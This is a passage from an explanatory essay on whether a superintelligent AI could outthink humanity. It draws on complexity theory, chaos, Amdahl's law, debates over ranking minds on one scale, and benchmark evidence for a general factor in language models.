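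The model needed different assumptions rather than more data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed three things about the same kind of model. They gave it positions as continuous numbers instead of thousands of unrelated labels, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited its input to the most recent positions. When the input included many past positions, the model fitted ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had, but when it included only the most recent ones, the model began to represent Newton's forces. In Newton's mechanics the next position depends only on the last two, so restricting the input steered the model towards the right kind of law. Liu and colleagues knew the answer when they chose these assumptions, whereas a scientist facing an unknown law has to guess them.

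In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy considers that guess the hard part. He argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by looking for patterns, so Einstein must have leapt to its axioms in some other way. Zahavy thinks language models could do the deductions that follow but are "structurally incapable" of the leap. Yudkowsky also holds that very little data can lead to a great theory, but he and Zahavy disagree about what kind of mind could find one that way.

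Other researchers have tried to re-create Einstein's position by training models only on old texts. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article for a Chinese science newspaper, 张 (2026) reported that one model trained on nothing later than 1900 produced the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the quantum theory of light. But it mostly failed and imitated the language of its sources. Another model, meant to be trained on nothing after 1930, could answer some questions about the 1950s because later material had slipped into its training data.

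AI does better when it can run experiments, which Vinge's prisoner and the AI watching through Yudkowsky's webcam could not do. ARIA, a British research funding agency, gave AI agents instruments to study five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws unlike those on Earth. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (ARIA, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship in a world about cause and effect. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three of the five laws. These scores are generous, because ARIA counted each model's best run out of three and did not penalise wrong laws. Still, the agents discovered rules they could not have read about, which counts against the idea that language models can only repeat what they know.

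### Searches that double

Speed can achieve little even on some problems that need no outside data, where a fast mind should have the greatest advantage. Suppose a foundation must decide which of a list of projects to fund, and the projects affect one another so much that the only way to find the best combination is to try them all. Ten projects give 1,024 combinations, and each further project doubles the number. If a computer can check every combination of at most 50 projects in a day, one that is a million times faster can handle 70 projects, because twenty doublings multiply the number of combinations by about a million. A million copies of the faster computer, sharing the work perfectly, could handle 90.

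Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that this kind of result is a better guide to what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence, which has no technical definition. Such results come from computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The field's most famous question is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly. If the two were equal, no problem with quickly checked answers would require a search that keeps doubling in length as the problem grows.

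Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. In June 2026, Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that readers hoping to prove it would fail even at questions that ought to be far simpler. A related belief, the exponential-time hypothesis, held that the work needed to solve a standard NP problem called 3-SAT must multiply by at least some fixed factor with each added choice. In October, as Computational Complexity reported, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. This means that 3-SAT has methods whose work doubles only every ten choices, or every hundred, at least once the problem is large enough. If the work doubles every ten choices, a million-fold speed-up lets a machine handle 200 more choices, instead of the 20 it would gain if the work doubled with each choice. A better method can therefore help far more than a faster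 machine, and finding better methods is itself a kind of thinking.

Gwern's main reply is that the complexity argument concerns the worst case. The theorems cover methods that always find the exact best answer for every problem, which people rarely need. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 60 cities there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible trips, so nobody could try them all. Yet researchers have found the exact best route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible for a world tour of 1.9 million.

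Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that if P and NP differ, the limit applies to brains as well as computers. Machines would only need better rules of thumb than ours to outdo people. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, Fortnow calls the present situation "Optiland", because AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while encryption stays secure.

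Complexity theory still has some practical value. In an online discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI*, a commenter argued that the theory is a decent guide to difficulty, since sorting a list is easy in theory and in practice, while simulating quantum mechanics is hard in both. The limit of 20 extra choices does hold for problems where each added choice doubles the work. But it limits only how much larger a problem the faster machine can solve, not how much better its answers are on problems of ordinary size.

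### Predicting and steering

Prediction has a similar limit. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson point out that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than historical averages. They argue that no amount of intelligence can remove limits of this kind, because every measurement has some error.

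If an error multiplies by *e* (about 2.7) in each period of length τ, an initial error ε grows to an unacceptable size Δ after a time

T = τ × ln(Δ/ε).

Making the measurements a million times more accurate extends the forecast by τ × ln(1,000,000), or about 14 times the error-growth time τ. If τ is one day, the forecast extends about two weeks further. Faster thinking alone would not provide this gain, because it does not improve the thermometers.

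*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a ball bouncing between three round bumpers, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres apart. Two paths that start slightly apart strike the curved surface at slightly different angles, and by the next bumper the gap between them has grown at least fivefold. An error of a tenth of a millimetre in the ball's starting position grows larger than a bumper's radius after four bounces. An error the size of an atom, a million times smaller, does so after twelve. Quantum mechanics rules out knowing the position much more precisely than that, so no mind could predict the thirteenth bounce.

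Good pinball players get around this by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up ramps where its path is predictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes a broader objection, that the same argument would imply people can't plan, since they also live in a chaotic world, yet they do. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes superintelligence impossible, but Heninger and Johnson claimed only that chaos limits some abilities. They also accepted that a superintelligence might predict averages where it could not predict particular events, and might find patterns that people have missed.

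A controller can also steer a system without predicting it far ahead. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright. A commenter on *You can’t predict a game of pinball* argued that the more someone can control events, the less they need long-range forecasts. In Heninger's game, a machine that could nudge the ball after every bounce would only have to predict the next bounce. Speed is an advantage here because a ball moving at a metre a second crosses the gap between bumpers in a twentieth of a second, which is too quick for a person to react but gives a computer plenty of time.

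Steering a chaotic system requires constant contact, though. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* observed that such a system stops doing what you want once you lose contact with it. A machine that only answers questions cannot steer anything by itself, and if people have to make each correction, the corrections happen at human speed.

### The part that stays slow

A third limit, Amdahl's law, comes from computer engineering. It is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, and describes what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *f* of the work cannot be sped up and the rest runs *s* times faster, the whole job runs

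1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* becomes, this can never exceed 1/*f*. Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks a million times faster does its nine years of thinking in under five minutes, but the project still takes a year, so the overall gain is just under tenfold.

| Share that cannot be sped up | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
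|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 999 |

When a tenth of the work is fixed, most of the benefit comes from the first hundredfold speed-up, and a further ten-thousandfold adds almost nothing. For such work, the size of the fixed share therefore matters much more than whether a machine would think 10,000 or a million times faster than people.

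The share of time spent waiting can change. If the year of waiting consists of twelve month-long experiments, and none depends on the result of another, the machine could design them all in advance and a laboratory could run them side by side in a month. The maximum gain would then rise from 10 to 120. A mind that thinks better, and not only faster, might also need fewer experiments, which is the useful point in *That Alien Message*. Amdahl's law also applies to only one job at a time. A machine with many copies could work on a thousand year-long projects at once and produce a thousand times as much, without finishing any of them sooner.

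### Does extra thinking bring less and less?

All three limits involve diminishing returns, in which each further increase in thinking brings a smaller gain. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes at length, used this idea to argue against Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose a team of people, at level 1, can build an AI at level 2, and that the difficulty of building a mind grows with the square of its level. The AI can do twice as much work as the team in the same time, but that is only enough to build an AI at level 2.8. The next two AIs reach levels 3.4 and 3.7, and no later one passes level 4.

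The result depends heavily on how quickly difficulty is assumed to grow. If difficulty grows in proportion to the level, each generation doubles the last and the series has no limit. If it grows as the level to the power of 1.1, the series levels off at 2,048 times the level of the original team. So even with diminishing returns, a machine could still far surpass any human group. Nobody knows the right exponent, or whether a single number could describe the level of a mind. Naam's model also keeps computing power fixed, and Gwern objects that a capable AI could obtain more.

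Gwern adds that a small advantage in thinking can produce a large advantage in results. Someone who wins 51% of even-money bets has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 equal bets. In a contest where the best competitor takes the whole prize, such as a race for a patent, a slight lead can be enough to win it.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman take the opposite view of long-term goals. As AI Impacts summarises their argument, great skill helps in short-term tasks, where detailed prediction is possible. Over longer periods, even the best strategies rely on simple rules of thumb, so a superior mind gains less. This is plausible for a company's ten-year plan, where chance events matter more than clever calculation, but less convincing for a ten-year effort to prove a theorem, because chance doesn't change what is true in mathematics.

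*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* frames the disagreement as a question of how much predictable structure people have yet to discover. If they have already found nearly all of it, a faster or better mind has little left to find. But that claim would be hard to prove, because the same argument would have to rule out the further progress most people expect from human scientists.

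## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale

Naam's model of an intelligence explosion gives every mind a level, from 1 for the human team to 3.7 for one of the later AIs. Premise 6, that a machine's separate gains add up to one overall superiority, seems to require a similar number. A machine might read faster than any person and be better at algebra, but be worse at judging whether a witness is lying. Someone has to decide how to combine those differences into one ranking, and several critics argue that any way of doing so is arbitrary.

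### Kelly's squirrel

Kevin Kelly, who doubted that faster thought would speed up progress very much, made a more basic objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He compared a single scale of intelligence to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with people at the top. Every living species has three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so in that sense a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person.

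Kelly tests the idea of a single scale by asking for a ranking of eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Zoologists have no measure that could produce one. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent than people in other ways. Kelly thinks AI will likewise include many new kinds of mind that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman, much as an aeroplane flies with propellers and fixed wings, which no animal has.

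The animals show that some pairs of minds can't be clearly ranked, but other pairs might be. A buyer may be unable to rank a house with a larger garden against one nearer the station, but a house that is larger, warmer, cheaper and nearer the station than another is the better buy. Kelly predicts that AIs will outdo people at many kinds of thinking, but that no single AI will be better at everything people do. This gives "smarter than humans" a clear meaning, because a machine that did everything better would be smarter than people in any ordinary sense. His real claim is that nobody will build such a machine, which evidence could settle.

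Kelly also asked why the limit of intelligence should be far above us rather than at our level. We already know that the limit is higher in some dimensions, since chess programs and calculators are far better than any person at chess and arithmetic. He ended by admitting that he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

### Strange intelligence

A more careful version of the objection comes from the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Their argument has five steps:

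1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. The number of possible goals and environments is enormous, and a mind can be good at some and hopeless at others. People can learn languages easily but can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.
3. To reduce all this to one number, somebody must divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts, score the system on each and combine the scores.
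4. No list of tasks and no set of weights is the correct one. If Model X gives a system a score of 3.56, some equally plausible Model Y will give it a very different one.
5. Any single scale of intelligence is therefore arbitrary.

The fourth step is the most open to challenge. If one underlying quantity accounted for most of a system's performance on most tasks, different lists and weights would produce much the same ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a quantity exists. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks people have several separate abilities rather than a single general one. But this is a factual question, and statistics from test scores are of some relevance to it.

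The two philosophers build on Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", AIs that far exceed people at some tasks and fall far below them at others. She includes chatbots, which have superhuman skills but have struggled with basic tasks such as counting. Her examples include Llama 2, a 2023 model, so these particular weaknesses may be out of date. Schneider points out that engineers would have to "dumb down" such a system in some respects to make it match a normal adult. Anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a sign that superintelligence is near might therefore never see one.

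Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses form a pattern unlike ours. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program will mislabel it. A 2019 experiment found that these programs respond consistently to image features that people can't see, which counts against the criticism, often made, that such mistakes prove the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody regards as evidence that people lack intelligence. They conclude that we can infer little about a system's other abilities from one absurd error or one brilliant result, such as a high score on an IQ test.

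This is a good reason not to infer that a machine is superior overall from a list of its successes. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages as long as human and machine minds have different architectures, and that does not follow from their argument about scales. A calculator has a very different architecture from a brain, yet it outperforms people at all four operations of arithmetic.

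### A formula for every possible mind

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the most ambitious attempt to rank minds on a single scale. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence before defining it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from almost the same definition but conclude that minds can't be ranked on a single scale.

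Legg and Hutter imagine a system and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the system an observation and a numerical reward, and the system replies with an action. In their example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a few rounds and change the guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this framework, because the environment can give rewards for anything.

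The universal intelligence of a system is its expected reward in every environment, weighted by the simplicity of each environment and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the system, which means any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
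- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the system can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen "reference machine", which is in effect a programming language.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each additional bit of complexity.
- Υ(π) is the system's final score.

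An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 30-bit description has a weight of about a billionth. Success in the simpler one therefore counts about a million times as much.

Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and they can't all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because intelligent reasoners prefer simple explanations. Almost everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. People prefer 10 because "add two each time" is a simpler rule, and a system that also favours simpler rules will tend to do well on Legg and Hutter's measure.

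The measure puts some systems in a sensible order. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats them, would score higher. AIXI scores highest. It considers every possible environment and always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, but it is purely theoretical because no computer could run it.

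Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank on their measure. The human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they wondered whether some learning programs might already match it. They could not check, because no program can calculate K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes the original measure as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for scoring real systems directly. So even if the measure is the right scale, it provides no evidence that any machine outthinks humanity.

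### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter considered K to be nearly independent of the reference machine. A short program can translate from one machine's language to another's, so changing machines lengthens any description by at most the length of the translator. If the translator is 20 bits long, a million-bit description becomes at most 1,000,020 bits long. That hardly matters for measuring complexity, but an environment's weight halves with each bit added to its description, so the same 20 bits can reduce the weight to about a millionth of what it was.

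Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of reference machine can overturn a ranking. They described an environment in which the first action brings either the maximum reward forever or nothing. A contrived reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so that every system scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. If AIXI's first action is one that brings nothing, then AIXI, the most intelligent system on the original scale, ends up at the bottom. Any system that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum on some reference machine.

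Leike and Hutter called the measure, which Hutter had helped devise, "entirely subjective". They also called these reference machines unnatural, and hoped their results would guide the search for a natural one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to use the machine with the fewest internal states. Another idea is to accept only machines that a short program can translate into some standard language, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The contrived machines show that the formula alone can't settle whether a person or an AI is more intelligent, so it doesn't rule out either Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X or their Model Y. They don't prove that all reasonable machines would give conflicting answers.

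### Coming first on every task

The difficulty is much smaller when one system is better at everything. The table gives imaginary scores out of 100 for three systems on four tasks. The last two columns combine the scores, first with equal weights and then with 40% each for diagnosis and disputes and 10% each for the other two tasks.

| System | Diagnosing illness | Translating contracts | Planning deliveries | Settling disputes | Equal weights | 40/10/10/40 weights |
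|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 30 | 80 | 60 | 69 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 90 | 20 | 65 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 87 |

System B ranks above A with equal weights but below it with the other weights. A courier firm might reasonably prefer B and a clinic A, so the objection to a single scale is right about these two. But C ranks first under any weights, because it has the highest score in every column.

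The same reasoning applies to Legg and Hutter's formula. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats their measure as one of a large family, in which each environment can have any non-negative weight. If one system does better than another in every environment with a positive weight, it scores higher on every measure in the family. The scores don't have to be averaged, as long as doing better at a task never lowers the total.

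One system dominates another if it is better at every task on a list. Premise 6 requires only dominance across the tasks that matter, not a single scale. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is close to this, since it requires a system to exceed people in "virtually all" domains of interest.

The word "virtually" allows a few exceptions, and with an exception the ranking again depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose C scored only 70 at settling disputes, ten points below A. If the other three tasks had equal weights, A would rank higher overall only if disputes had more than about 79% of the total weight. A single weakness like this therefore matters little to the overall comparison unless the task is far more important than all the others combined.

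Dominance over all of humanity is much harder to achieve than dominance over one person. If A were a single doctor, C's translations would only have to be better than that doctor's, which might be poor. If A is humanity, each of its scores is the best that any group of people can manage, so C has to beat the best people at every task, including medical specialists at diagnosis and professional translators at translating contracts.

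Someone still has to choose which tasks go in the columns. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object that any list of tasks that matter to people is biased towards human interests. This is a fair criticism of a general theory of intelligence, but the God in a box is by definition a machine that thinks better than people, so human interests are a reasonable place to start. The machine's methods don't have to resemble ours. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a radically non-human AI can still be compared with people on dimensions such as reasoning, planning and scientific ability.

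### No free lunch

No system can be better than a different one at every possible task, though this doesn't rule out being better at every task that matters. Leike and Hutter proved this for all environments that a computer could simulate. If two systems differ, they choose different actions in some situation. A programmer could write an environment that leads to that situation, then rewards one choice forever and the other never. Each system therefore beats the other in some environment, however badly it does elsewhere.

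The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, lead to a similar conclusion. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them as showing that no single learning method works best for every problem. For example, suppose someone sees a row of five lights, each red or green, and has to predict the sixth. If every possible row of six is equally likely, red follows any given five lights as often as green does, so a statistician will be right half the time, the same as a person who always says "red".

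The statistician gains an advantage only when some rows are more likely than others. This is true in real life, where traffic lights and seasons follow patterns. The theorems therefore show that no method is best without some assumption about the problems it will face, but they leave open whether a machine could beat people at every problem people actually have. An adult can be better than a six-year-old at every kind of arithmetic, even though one could invent a world that rewards the child's mistakes. People don't need a machine that does well in invented worlds like that, such as one where hospitals punish correct diagnoses.

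### Can one machine be best at everything?

Kelly also argues that trade-offs prevent any one mind from being the best even at just the tasks that matter. "You cannot optimize every dimension," he wrote, and he compared a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably and none very well. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a group can outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does.

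Goldfeder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, support this view in more detail. A system with a fixed amount of energy and computing power has less of both for each task as the number of tasks grows. Training a model on several tasks at once can help if the tasks have something in common, but it can also make the model worse if they compete for the same parts of it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded by specializing in that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that tasks as different as protein folding and laundry folding should be handled by separate AI systems.

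But they allow that a general system could match the specialists if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each question to a separate part of itself. Some language models already do this, using only a selected portion of their parameters for each piece of text. A Swiss army knife is worse than a set of full-sized tools because it has to fit in a pocket, and a human brain similarly has to fit in a skull. But an operator can enlarge a computer to make room for more specialized parts.

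The trade-off argument also compares the machine with specialized programs, when to dominate people it only has to be better than people. A general machine may well be worse at chess than a program of the same size that only plays chess. But Goldfeder and colleagues point out that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human player ever. A general machine could devote a small part of its capacity to chess, fall well short of the best chess program and still beat everyone alive.

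Trade-offs are a bigger obstacle where the human standard is high and the machine has little capacity to spare. A machine made of specialised parts also needs a way to choose between them and combine their answers. A question about the safe dose of a drug can go to a medical part, but a dispute over whether a hospital should have stopped a drug trial involves medicine, statistics and law, and three excellent separate answers might not make one good one. Combining specialised parts is therefore a better answer to Kelly for tasks that are easy to separate than for those that involve several fields at once.

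### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported the remark and the dispute that followed. LeCun argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said people are bad at chess because they can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory, which is also why computers beat them easily.

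Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains, like large AI models, are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 than that they played chess imperfectly.

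Goldfeder and colleagues replied in February 2026 that they doubted brains are even approximately Turing machines. They argued that it would make little difference if they were, because people with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Kelly had made much the same point in 2017, when he wrote that all computation is equivalent only if one ignores time. Both sides therefore agree that people can learn a wide range of things and that no finite mind can learn everything. They disagree mostly about whether to call such a mind "general".

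LeCun's side of the argument is less of an obstacle to the God in a box than it first appears, because if people are good at only a narrow range of tasks, a machine has fewer things to beat them at. Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal for AI, meaning a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can learn useful tasks that people can't do. Such a system would only have to be able to become the best at each task, not be the best at all of them at once. But an operator with enough computers could adapt a different copy to each task, and the copies together might then dominate. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so they too need somebody to choose the tasks that form the columns of the table.

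Some would measure a system by how quickly it learns new skills, which a table of existing tasks can miss. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* (2026) reports that LeCun still denied that current language models are intelligent, because he thinks real intelligence appears when a mind solves new problems without prior training. A machine could lead on every task in the table today and still fall behind people when an unfamiliar disease or a new kind of legal dispute creates a new task. To keep outthinking humanity, it would also have to be better than people at problems nobody had thought to test.

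## What AI test scores show about general ability

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to ranking minds on one scale would be much weaker if systems that are better at one task were nearly always better at the others. Psychologists have studied whether this pattern holds in people for more than a century. AI researchers can now study it in language models using scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as answering exam questions or repairing bugs in real software.

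### Correlation and the general factor

The table gives imaginary scores out of 100 for five models on three tests.

| Model | Algebra | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| E | 60 | 80 | 40 |

Models that do well in algebra also tend to do well in law and coding. Algebra scores have a correlation of 0.9 with scores on each of the other two tests, and law and coding scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, 0 means they have no such connection, and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.

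Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, meaning the differences among the models. It usually rescales the tests first, so that one with widely spread scores does not dominate. Here the best sum gives the three tests nearly equal weight and captures 91% of the variance, so a single number for each model would preserve most of what the table contains. If the tests had nothing in common, the best sum would capture only a third. When K tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, the first component captures this share of the variance:

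(1 + (K − 1) × *r*) / K

Ten tests with correlations of 0.5, for example, give 55%.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively. He explained this by a single general factor, *g*, that underlies performance on all of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts that one component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in human scores. Psychologists have also calculated *g* from independently designed sets of tests, and the results correlate above 0.95, so people's ranking on *g* hardly depends on which set is used.

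Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real property of the brain. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied that each test draws on many small abilities and that different tests share some of them. A crossword and a history quiz both need vocabulary and memory, so scores on them would correlate even if there were no general ability.

A general factor also describes only differences among the test takers. If every model in the table had scored 40 points lower in law, the correlations and the 91% would not change. So a group of models could show a very strong general factor even if all of them were very bad at something that people find easy.

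### One factor or several?

Early studies of language models found different numbers of factors underlying test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compares two of them. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on a collection of benchmarks called HELM and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a single general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance. The average correlation was 0.73.

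These results can be reconciled. Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so models strong in one tended to be strong in the others. A general factor could sit above all three, as *g* sits above broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the usual account of human intelligence. The sample of 29 models is also very small for separating three factors.

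*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. It attributes this partly to flawed benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. Overlapping tests can produce a strong general factor even if they all measure one narrow skill, such as arithmetic. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" for a similar reason. Their tests covered a narrower range than a full human intelligence test, which includes spatial puzzles as well as verbal ones.

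Epoch AI has compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test would.

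These figures are so high partly because the models come from different years. Epoch AI's data on one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). The later model would beat the earlier one on almost any test, so including both raises nearly every correlation. Similarly, foot size would correlate with vocabulary in a study that included both toddlers and adults.

Krakauer measured how much release dates affect the general factor. He collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of his core benchmarks, and found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component still accounted for 77%, and all the correlations were still positive, so a model that scored above the trend in mathematics usually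 did so in other subjects too. Release dates therefore exaggerate the general factor but do not fully account for it.

Krakauer also argued that the factor is getting weaker as developers specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. On a set of four benchmarks, it fell to 64% among the four newest models. These samples are tiny, and when Krakauer shuffled the scores to see what chance alone would produce, he could not confirm a second factor in any period. The first period was twice as long as the second, so its models may have differed more in age, which would raise the 92% figure.

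He also concluded that models gain some skills at the expense of others, because seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative after he removed the general factor, with an average of −0.24. But simple arithmetic would produce nearly the same average. The general factor weights the five tests almost equally, so what remains of each model's five scores after removing it must add up to roughly zero. Five sets of remainders that vary equally and add up to zero always have an average correlation of −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative, such as those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and writing code (0.53).

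### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The high correlations encouraged Epoch AI to combine benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones.
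- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above that level scores 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%.

A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Because the sets of benchmarks used for different models overlap, they can compare models that share no benchmark, as a coach can compare two runners who have never raced each other by looking at their results against the same opponents.

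Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. The scale has no maximum, and a model's score can change as new results come in. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about level with it at the top of the index. Fable 5.2 is thus 24 points above GPT-5, which is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

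Ho and colleagues admit that their method assumes a single number can capture a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case". They made this assumption for simplicity. The method still works fairly well, and on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at repairing software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

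Two models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software benchmarks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a different set of tasks. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall but was poor at software engineering.

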